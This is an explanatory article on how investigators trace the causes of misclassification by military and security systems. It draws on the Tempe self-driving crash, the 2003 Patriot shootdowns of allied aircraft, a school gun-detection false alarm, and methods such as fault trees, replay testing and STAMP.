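# How the causes of misclassification by military and security AI are investigated

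## What military and security systems classify, and how they get it wrong

In military and security work, misclassification means that an automated system, or the people relying on it, put an object, place or person in the wrong category. On the evening of 20 October 2025, gun-detection software at Kenwood High School in Maryland flagged a student on camera as possibly armed. Safety staff cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but the principal missed the cancellation and reported the alert, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The student told The Baltimore Banner that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, finding only a crisp packet.

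Armed forces, police and other security bodies use automated classification systems because software can process more radar returns, camera feeds and records than any staff could. These systems range from missile batteries that distinguish aircraft from missiles to programs that compile lists of buildings to bomb. When one contributes to a death or a wrongful arrest, investigators try to establish where the mistake arose. A wrong label usually passes through several machines and people before anyone acts on it, so blaming "the AI" or "the operator" rarely identifies the source of the mistake.

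### From detection to the decision to act

Four judgements come between a sensor reading and a shot or an arrest. Detection determines whether something is there. Classification determines what kind of thing it is (a missile or an aircraft, a rifle or a broom). Identification determines whose it is or, for a person, who it is. The last judgement is whether to act, which depends on information that sensors don't provide, such as the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may fire).

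*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) divides a missile crew's work in much the same way. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had by then studied air defence systems for more than 35 years. The crew first asks what an object is and whose it is, then whether it is hostile and a valid target, and finally whether to engage it. A correct answer to one question does not settle the next. An enemy aircraft, for example, could be a medical flight that nobody may lawfully attack. If the radar reports a missile where there is none, working out whose missile it is will not correct the error.

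### Air defence, recognition models and decision support

Rule-based air defence systems are the oldest of these systems. Patriot, the US Army's mobile missile system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles, sorts objects by rules that engineers wrote in advance. Its radar detects, classifies, identifies and tracks objects in the sky. A computer in the control station processes the results, and each target is labelled unknown, friendly or hostile, according to the US Army manual chapter *Patriot Air Defense System*. Targets labelled hostile may then be engaged. Aegis, which combines radar, computers and missiles, does similar work on US Navy warships.

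How much a label matters depends on the operating mode. Hawley explains that in semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so a wrong label can lead it to fire if the operator does nothing.

This section includes accidents involving Patriot and Aegis, although many people would not call these systems AI because their classic versions did not learn their categories from data. *The Business of Military AI*, a study by Toh and Ayoub (2026) for the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University, reports that the Pentagon defines AI as "technology that performs tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence". Telling a missile from a fighter jet is such a task. The accidents are also useful to study because, Hawley argues, the lessons of older automation apply directly to newer systems, especially how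 hard it is for people to supervise a mostly automated system. His argument is stronger for the people involved than for the software, because an investigator can read a written rule and see why it gave a result, but a learned model has no such rule to read.

Learned models form the second family. Developers train a model on many labelled examples, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Given a new image, the model returns a score for each category it was trained on. Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 with Palantir, Google and other companies, used this method to pick out people and objects of interest in drone footage and satellite imagery. Omnilert, the school software in Maryland, searches camera frames for people and the objects around them. Facial recognition software uses learned models to identify people. It converts a face into a list of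 numbers and measures how close that list is to those of faces already on file.

Decision-support systems combine data from many sensors and databases to propose or rank targets, while people decide whether to attack. The best-known example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven but does much more. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. When an officer selects a target on that picture, the system identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike it and proposes a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that commanders had previously needed eight or nine separate systems for this.

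In late 2024 the system also gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude. Commanders could now generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After a strike, the software could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Klare reports that by May 2026 the US government had barred Anthropic from military work, after the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and that the military had recruited OpenAI and others to replace it.

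Maven's use has grown quickly, from about 50,000 people in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official whose talk was reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day. No public figure exists for how many of those targets were wrong, but an error rate of one in a thousand would mean 13 wrong targets.

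### Where an error can enter

Some errors start before the software classifies anything. A camera may capture an object in poor light or half hidden by a hand. Electromagnetic interference can create a radar return where there is no object, and Hawley traces one false missile report in 2003 to such interference.

Radar software joins successive returns into a track, the record it keeps of one moving object's position, speed, height and assigned identity. The software has to guess which returns belong together, so two aircraft flying close together can merge into one track, one aircraft can appear as two, and an identity can end up attached to the wrong object. The US Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) describes how operators label a track and then pass the information on as fast as possible by data link, voice and text. This helps everyone who receives a correct label, but it also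 spreads mistakes. The same doctrine calls for "great caution" when defenders let machines identify aircraft on their own.

Systems can also fail to share data at all. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which the system shot down two allied aircraft. The board's task force wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" because the communication links and the means of matching tracks from different sensors were missing. People tended to assume that Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar planes routinely exchanged data and matched their tracks.

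Identification friend or foe (IFF) is meant to prevent attacks on one's own side. A radar station sends a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with the right code. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing answer proves little. The aircraft may be hostile, a civilian plane without military equipment, or a friend with a broken transponder or the wrong code, or the query itself may have failed. A Defense Science Board task force found that Mode IV, the military IFF of the time, had "performed very poorly" in Iraq. Many training exercises had already exposed the weakness, and the task force said it was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it.

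The next possible source of error is the rule or model itself. A written rule fails in cases its writers did not foresee, such as a friendly jet whose flight path fits the description of a missile. Engineers call such software "brittle" because it works well on clear cases and badly on ambiguous ones. Learned models have a similar weakness because they do best on images that resemble their training examples, and nobody can list in advance all the ways a real scene will differ.

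Stored data can cause a misclassification even when every sensor and model works. A targeting database may give a building's position accurately but describe the building as it was years ago. An outdated description of this kind is the leading explanation for the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Software that ranks targets from such a database will rank the building according to its old description.

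Errors can also occur at the last stage, in how the screen displays an alert or how a person reads it. At Kenwood High School, the principal opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the image. A state inspector general found that zooming in this way could cause a user to overlook the message cancelling the alert, The Baltimore Banner reported. The staff who reviewed the alert had done their job, but the error still reached the police.

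People may also accept a machine's output without questioning it, a tendency known as automation bias. Human review is the usual safeguard against all the earlier errors, but it adds little unless the reviewer has time, training and some independent information. A guard who sees only the blurred frame that the model misclassified is unlikely to correct the error. Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

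### False alarms, misses and the threshold between them

A false positive is a harmless or friendly thing that a system reports as a target, threat or match. A false negative is a real target, threat or match that the system misses. A system can make both errors at once, and Toh and Ayoub warn of military AI that marks civilians as targets while overlooking real threats.

The balance between false alarms and misses depends partly on the threshold, the score above which the system reports a detection. Suppose a model gives every object a score from 0 to 1 for how much it resembles a gun. With a threshold of 0.5, it will flag most guns, but also many phones and umbrellas. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes most of the phones, but also the guns that appear unclearly on camera. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better sensor,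 a better model or more information. Written rules contain thresholds too, such as the speed above which software treats an object as a missile. Whoever sets a threshold is deciding, knowingly or not, how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss.

How often an alert is right also depends on the base rate, the share of examined objects that belong to the category sought. Suppose a system scans 10,000 objects, of which 20 are weapons, and it detects 95% of the weapons and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless objects. It will find 19 of the weapons, but it will also flag about 100 of the 9,980 harmless objects. The operator will receive roughly 119 alerts, and about one in six will be right.

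In general, if *p* is the base rate, *d* the share of weapons detected and *f* the share of harmless objects flagged, then the share of alerts that are right is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* = 0.002, *d* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.01 this comes to 0.16. The table varies the example. All its figures are invented, and each row again assumes 10,000 objects.

| Case | Weapons present | True alerts | False alerts | Weapons missed | Share of alerts that are right |
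|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 20 | 19 | 100 | 1 | 16% |
| Higher threshold (80% of weapons detected, 0.1% of harmless objects flagged) | 20 | 16 | 10 | 4 | 62% |
| Original threshold, weapons rarer | 2 | about 2 | 100 | about 0 | 2% |
| Original threshold, weapons common | 2,000 | 1,900 | 80 | 100 | 96% |

The first, third and fourth rows describe the same software in different surroundings, where an alert ranges from almost certainly wrong to almost certainly right. A test on a range full of weapons can therefore make a system look much more reliable than it will be in a school corridor. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. In the original example, the system labels 99% of the objects correctly, but a system that never raised an alarm would score 99.8%.

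Real base rates can be more lopsided than these. During the 30 days of the 2003 campaign in Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friend to enemy at 4,000 to 1. It judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, there were millions of occasions when a unit could have observed a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure was likely to occur.

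A rough civilian comparison comes from the Maryland school system, which had received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023. Fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police, The Baltimore Banner reported from the inspector general's findings. The share of correct alerts may be higher, since staff might have no need to call the police about, say, a gun on an officer's belt.

### Immediate causes, contributing factors and root causes

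Explaining an error takes more than finding where it entered. An invented case illustrates the terms investigators use for the rest of the explanation. A camera at the gate of a supply depot runs a model that flags rifles, normally at a score threshold of 0.8. A contractor lowers the threshold to 0.6 for an exercise. No procedure requires anyone to check the setting afterwards, and it stays at 0.6. A week later, at dusk, a cleaner walks in with a broom handle over one shoulder, and the model returns a score of 0.65. The guard's screen shows the word "rifle" but not the score. The guard, eleven hours into a shift, holds the cleaner at gunpoint.

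The immediate cause is the event that directly produced the harm, which in this case was the guard acting on a false alert. A contributing factor is a condition that made the error more likely or worse but was not sufficient to cause it, such as the bad light, the long shift and the bare display.

A root cause is a condition without which the error would probably not have happened and whose correction would prevent similar errors. The missing check on the threshold meets both parts of this definition. With the threshold at 0.8, there would have been no alert, and a routine check would also have prevented alerts for other objects that score 0.65, such as umbrellas or tripods. The broom handle meets only the first part. Without it, the guard would have seen no alert that evening, but banning brooms would not prevent alerts for umbrellas. Dismissing the guard would not prevent similar errors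 either, because the threshold would stay the same.

Real cases are seldom this clear. An error can have more than one root cause, and investigators have to choose how far back to trace it. They may go from the setting to the missing procedure, and perhaps to the office that bought the system without asking for a procedure. They can also disagree about what would have happened under different conditions. If showing the score of 0.65 would have made the guard look again, and would make other guards do the same, the display is arguably a root cause too.

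Official statements often begin with the immediate cause because it is known first. On 6 December 2026 US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, said that an F-16 pilot had ejected two days earlier "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The command says a full investigation is under way, which will have to establish why the other aircraft's crew took the F-16 for a target and whether any automated system misled them.

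## How investigators find the cause of a misclassification

Investigators of a misclassification have to explain why the label was wrong and why nobody corrected it in time. They begin by preserving the evidence, then build a timeline from logs and recordings. Where they can, they replay the recorded data through the same version of the software, changing one condition at a time to see whether the error disappears. They also interview the crew. For each possible cause, they ask whether the error would have happened without it.

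Armed forces have strong reasons to investigate misclassifications well. Friendly fire caused six of the 33 British deaths and 19 of the 139 American deaths in the main combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war, according to Gadsden and Outteridge's (2006) paper on how British Boards of Inquiry look for underlying causes.

The most detailed public example involving classification software is civilian. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, published the software's changing labels almost second by second. No military inquiry is known to have published a comparable log for a learned model. The nearest precedent is the US Navy's 1988 inquiry into the shooting down of an Iranian airliner,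 which used recorded data from Aegis, a ship combat system that followed written rules rather than a learned model.

### Preserving the evidence

In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) rank an AI system's records by how quickly they disappear, and advise investigators to collect the most short-lived ones first. The contents of the processor's memory may last only until the next request. Logs last longer, if logging was on. The trained model and its training data last longest, but they usually stay with the developer, so the organisation that first notices the harm often cannot get the evidence that would best explain it.

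The conclusions investigators can reach depend on their access. With white-box access, they have the model and its training data. With grey-box access, they have the logs and settings of a model that someone else built. With black-box access, they see only inputs and outputs. An armed force that buys a model from a contractor may have only grey-box access, and an outside body investigating an air strike may not even have the image that went into the model.

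Investigators in Tempe had a good deal of access. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* identifies the exact software version (2018.071.3p1) and the date of the last sensor calibration, five days before the crash. The version matters because developers update their software, and testing an updated version means testing a different classifier. To address this, Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record tying an observed output to the model version and settings that produced it.

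In *FALC*, a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) recommend starting with ordinary paperwork, such as policies, audits and version histories, because investigators already know how to analyse it. To test the catalogue, they sorted 30 pieces of AI-related evidence from the public file on the Tempe crash. Four were recordings of the system in use, and the other 26 were mostly company policies, procedures and technical descriptions. None came from the collection of training data or the training of the model.

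### The timeline in Tempe

Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own driving software, which combined data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). The software labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal assumed from its label. For instance, it normally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary.

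Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Investigators built it from a playback of the car's sensor data.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Not considered to be in the car's way |
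| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | Treated as a new object with no history |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | History lost with the new label |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Label unchanged, so history and goal came into use |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary | Each change erased the history |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | History erased again |
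| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Label unchanged, but the goal was wrong |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software planned to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around it no longer possible; emergency recognised |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm sounded and a gradual slowdown was planned |

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. It also erased her previous positions each time it changed her label. Those positions would have shown that she was walking steadily across the road.

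Even after the software detected the emergency, the car did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the software sounded a warning instead. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

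Investigators checked Uber's data on the car's speed and movement against Volvo's separate recorders, and the two agreed. The labels came only from Uber's system, and Uber supplied the playback, so the timeline of labels depends on the company's records.

### Replaying the data and changing one condition

A playback of recorded outputs shows what the software did. In a replay, investigators feed the original sensor data through the software again, so they can change something and compare the results. The first run should use the same software version and settings as the original. If it does not reproduce the original labels, later comparisons are hard to interpret. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that some AI systems give different results from the same input, depending on details such as the random seed (the starting number for a program's random choices) or how earlier software prepared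 the data.

Uber ran the crash data through a version of its software from September 2018. According to the company, this version correctly labelled the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. The new version kept an object's history after relabelling, allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks, dropped the one-second delay and included other changes. The result is good evidence that better software could have prevented the crash, but finding out which changes mattered would have required separate runs.

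Volvo's simulation came closer to changing only one condition. The car had left the factory with automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies feared that the two radar systems would interfere with each other, and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize one command over another. Volvo simulated the crash with its braking system on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph before hitting her in the other three.

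The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had a stake in the result. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested the same model of car on a closed course with a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it, which makes Volvo's result more credible.

### Interviews, necessary conditions and Uber's organisation

The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed information from the driving software, just before the crash. The tablet's log showed no interactions during the last 19 minutes. Records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip, and a camera facing her showed her looking down for about five of the last six seconds.

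Investigators can use recordings to correct a witness's account, but interviews also give them information that no log contains. Uber's operators said that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and their training covered this. This made it hard to argue that the hazard was unforeseeable, even though the software made no allowance for it.

To find out whether an attentive operator could have prevented the crash, police drove the car at 5 mph towards an officer dressed like the pedestrian, at the same time of night. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. But the driver was moving slowly and knew what to look for, so the exercise tested the lighting better than it tested ordinary attention. Still, nothing blocked the operator's view during the last 5.6 seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the collision or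 made it less severe.

The software faults, the disabled brakes and the operator's distraction may all pass the test of necessity, since correcting any of them might have saved the pedestrian. The test is good at removing irrelevant conditions, but it does not rank the rest. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited as contributing factors the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

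Investigators found that Uber's test division had no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the video, although the few reviews it did had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

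### Fault trees, layered defences, HFACS and STAMP

Investigators use several methods to connect facts like these, and the method they choose affects what they notice.

To build a fault tree, an analyst works backwards from the unwanted event. At each step the analyst asks what would have to happen for the event above to occur, and joins the answers with "and" or "or". The collision in Tempe could happen only if the car failed to stop *and* the operator failed to intervene. The car could fail to stop only if Uber's software did not brake in time *and* Volvo's braking was off.

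Fault trees also allow a calculation of risk. If two failures are independent, the probability that both occur is the product of their separate probabilities:

*P*(A and B) = *P*(A) × *P*(B).

Suppose the software misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the operator misses one in 100. If their failures were independent, together they would miss one in 100,000. Independence is unlikely, because people watch less carefully when they seldom have to intervene. Uber's operator in Tempe was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. If an operator misses one pedestrian in three, the combined figure becomes one in 3,000. Analysts who treat a human monitor as an independent safeguard can therefore badly underestimate the risk. They may also overlook accidents in which nothing breaks. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the Tempe trip.

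The psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of cheese, with an accident happening when the holes in the slices line up. Some holes are mistakes by people at the scene, and others are weaknesses that managers or designers created long before. Investigators applying this model to Tempe would look at the safeguards that Uber had removed, especially the second operator and Volvo's automatic braking. The model is easy to explain, but it is little help in working out how one weakness led to another, and with hindsight an analyst can describe almost any missing precaution as a hole.

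The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which developed from Reason's ideas, sorts causes into four levels. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) summarises them as unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. Watching television at the wheel is an unsafe act, complacency and working alone are preconditions, the neglected video reviews are unsafe supervision, and the missing safety department is an organisational influence.

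HFACS helps investigators look beyond the person at the controls, and its standard categories let them compare many accidents. It is less useful for explaining software. An analyst could enter the relabelling rule as a defect in the operator's equipment, but that category would not explain why the rule made a crossing pedestrian look stationary. Ezell and colleagues have adapted the human-factors approach to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. They separate failures to observe, understand, decide and act, without assuming that the software thinks as people do. In their scheme, Uber's car observed the woman but failed to "understand" what she was.

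Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a different approach, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats safety as a problem of control. Each controller, whether a program, a person or an agency, acts on an internal model of the process it is supposed to keep safe. Accidents can happen when that model is wrong, even if every component works as designed. In the accompanying method, Causal Analysis based on STAMP (CAST), investigators map who controlled what and ask which safety limits each controller should have enforced, what information it received and why its decisions seemed reasonable at the time.

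A CAST analysis of Tempe could identify several failures of feedback. The software modelled the pedestrian as a stationary object or a bicycle travelling along a lane. The operator apparently trusted the car, which gave no warning until a fifth of a second before impact. Uber's managers had set rules for their operators but seldom checked whether anyone followed them. These failures would be hard to find by looking only for broken parts. The method's drawbacks are that it takes time, depends on how the analyst draws the map of control and does not rank causes.

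In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey applied the approach to a military misidentification in which US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. Blane, Rafferty and Stanton (2012), in *Human Factors Analysis of Accidents in System of Systems*, used the same case to review how well human-factors methods handle accidents involving several interacting systems. The case suits that review because the decision to fire depended on several crews and organisations. For a misclassification, it is sensible to use a fault tree for the equipment and CAST for the people and organisations around it.

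### What a learned model adds

In the Tempe inquiry, the NTSB explained very well what the wrong labels did, but was less clear about why the software produced them. Although it attributed the missing "pedestrian" label to the absence of a crosswalk, it also found that the software could identify pedestrians but did not account for them crossing elsewhere. The second finding explains the bad prediction better than the bad label. The public file contained no evidence about training data, so nobody outside Uber can tell whether the model had been trained on enough examples of people pushing bicycles.

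To explain a learned model's output, investigators need at least the exact model version, the input as the model received it, the score for each category and the threshold in use. Without the scores, they could not tell a confident mistake from a borderline one. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep logs for every component of a system and record what changed in each new version. Their proposals concern AI agents, but the same records would be useful for an image classifier.

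The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but it exempts systems used only for military purposes. Initial incident reports will probably explain little. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the European Commission at first asks only what went wrong and what the likely cause is, and leaves definitive root causes to a final report.

Once investigators have the model and the image it misclassified, they can alter the image and measure how the score changes. They might cover part of an object, brighten the scene or replace the background. If the "rifle" score falls sharply when they remove a shadow, the shadow probably contributed to the error. The changes should be small and realistic, because an unnatural edit, such as a grey square pasted over the image, may itself change the score in ways that have little to do with the original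 error.

To look for gaps in the training data, investigators first count how many examples resemble the misclassified object in shape, angle and lighting. A low count suggests that a gap in the data caused the error but does not prove it. Investigators can collect new images of similar objects and check whether the model also gets those wrong, then retrain it with such images added. Retraining changes many things at once, so they should repeat it several times before attributing any improvement to the added images. Staeves and colleagues caution that there is not yet a reliable forensic technique for predicting how particular data will affect a trained model, and that investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether someone introduced a property deliberately.

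Attribution maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output. For example, a map might highlight a tractor's raised arm as the reason for the label "launcher". But different methods can produce different maps for the same output. Some produce much the same map even after a researcher has scrambled the model's learned numbers, so those maps mostly trace the outlines in the picture. Investigators can use a convincing map to decide what to alter in the next test, but they should not treat it as proof of the cause.

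Staeves and colleagues found that nobody had yet evaluated explanation methods of this kind for their value as forensic evidence, and they consider the model itself "often best treated as a last resort". Dehghantanha and Homayoun likewise regard techniques that need access to a model's internals as sources of clues, not automatic proof of cause. This advice is sound for explanation methods but applies less to replay and altered inputs, which test the model's behaviour directly and do not require anyone to interpret its internals.

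### A tractor labelled as a launcher

In an invented case, a surveillance drone films a farm at dusk, and its model labels a tractor as a rocket launcher. The software raises an alert for any score above 0.70. The crew reports a launcher, and an air strike kills the driver. Investigators consider four possible causes, which are a sensor fault, a training gap, a low alert threshold and a warning that the crew did not read.

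| Candidate cause | Record to examine | Evidence for it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | Raw image, image as the model received it, sensor fault log | Smearing, dead pixels or distortion | Substitute a clean image of the same tractor |
| Training gap | Exact model version, inventory of training images | Few or no similar tractors | Try new photographs, then retrain with them added |
| Low threshold | Score, threshold, log of changes to settings | A score only just above 0.70 | Raise the threshold and count the real launchers missed |
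| Unread warning | Log of what the screen displayed, crew interviews | A warning that nobody acknowledged | Give other crews the same scene with a clearer warning |

The saved image is sharp and the fault log is empty. A clean photograph of the tractor scores 0.90, almost the same as the original 0.91, so the investigators rule out a sensor fault. The high score also suggests that the threshold setting was not the cause. Raising it to 0.85 would not have stopped the alert, and raising it to 0.92 would make the system miss a third of real launchers.

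The inventory lists 900 images of tractors, none with a front loader raised. The investigators photograph 100 tractors with raised loaders, and the model labels 43 of them as launchers. With the loaders lowered, it mislabels two. When they edit the original image to lower the loader, the score falls to 0.12. They then retrain the model five times with raised loaders included, and every new version scores the original image below 0.30. The lack of raised loaders in the training data is therefore a root cause.

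The screen log shows that a warning, "Single view: confirm from another angle", appeared in a side panel for three seconds, but not whether anyone read it. The crew members say they did not, but people who know how a strike ended may misremember it. So the investigators put other crews in a simulator. Two out of ten crews fly a second pass with the original display, compared with eight out of ten when the warning is in the centre of the screen. The tractor is easy to recognise from the second pass. The display is therefore probably a second root cause.

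If the drone had saved only the word "launcher", the investigators could not have told whether the score was 0.91 or 0.71. They might then have recommended a higher threshold, and the next tractor with a raised loader would have set off the same alert.

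## Faulty classification rules: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three men aboard. Both times the system had reported an incoming missile. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery. US units made 11 Patriot engagements during the campaign, so nearly one in five destroyed a friendly aircraft. Patriot classified objects by written rules, and British investigators were able to identify a fault in one of them after the loss of the Tornado.

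### How Patriot distinguished missiles from aircraft

Patriot's computer compares each track with stored descriptions of threats, using the object's flight profile (how its speed, height and direction change over time) and other characteristics, including whether it answers an IFF query. Two of these descriptions mattered in 2003. A tactical ballistic missile falls steeply and very fast towards its target. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's transmissions, so the radar's crew sees a fast object coming straight at them. A jet descending towards a nearby airfield can briefly look much the same. The exact limits in Patriot's rules are not public.

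In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator had to authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the crew had few opportunities to influence how the system handled an engagement, and Hawley describes it as "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". An engineer at the manufacturer told him that its logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse.

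When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too quickly for people to direct every step of an engagement. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but the Army ended it confident in the automatic mode.

The Army had already seen Patriot misclassify tracks in a series of operational tests before 2003, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the soldiers who use it. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the test results did not inform crew training or tactics. Developers assumed that operators would make up for the software's errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

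### The Tornado and the anti-radiation missile rule

Early on 23 March 2003, Tornado ZG710 was the second of two aircraft returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The RAF held a Board of Inquiry into its loss, and the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings.

The Tornado had just begun its descent towards the base when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading directly towards them. The battery sent an IFF query and received no answer. The track met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's rules of engagement allowed them to fire at one in self-defence. They launched an interceptor, which hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

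The board gave the Patriot missile as the immediate cause. It then listed eight contributory factors, without stating that their order reflected their importance:

1. Patriot's criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles
2. The rules of engagement for such missiles
3. Patriot firing doctrine and crew training
4. The battery's autonomous operation
5. Patriot's IFF procedures
6. The condition of the Tornado's IFF
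7. Aircraft routing and airspace control
8. Orders and instructions

The classification criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them as soon as it began to descend. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria would have recognised fewer kinds of missile, but that would have mattered little if Iraq did not have the others.

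Once the computer had applied the wrong label, the rules of engagement allowed the crew to act on it. Firing doctrine made matters worse because the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had about one minute to decide, and the board believed that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The board found that the crew were fully trained, contrary to a press report preserved in the AI Incident Database that called them inexperienced. But it also found that their training had concentrated on generic threats and neglected both Iraq's actual weapons and how to recognize false alarms, which shifts the criticism from the soldiers to the people who designed their training.

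The battery was also still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without an IFF reply.

Both the battery and the Tornado had IFF problems. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 successfully before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during its mission. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure, which would not always have triggered a cockpit warning. The board ruled out the possibility that the navigator had switched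 the system off. It concluded that the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely, although loading them would have made no difference if the power failure disabled every mode.

A procedure existed for aircraft with a failed IFF, but the crew could use it only if they knew it had failed. The crew followed the published speed and height rules for returning to base. The planners who wrote those rules had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach.

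### The F/A-18 and the order to bring launchers to ready

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an additional check before each shot. They told batteries to leave the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when Patriot reported a ballistic missile near Karbala in central Iraq. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Because they were in that mode, the order caused the first available launcher to fire, and the interceptor destroyed one of the jets.

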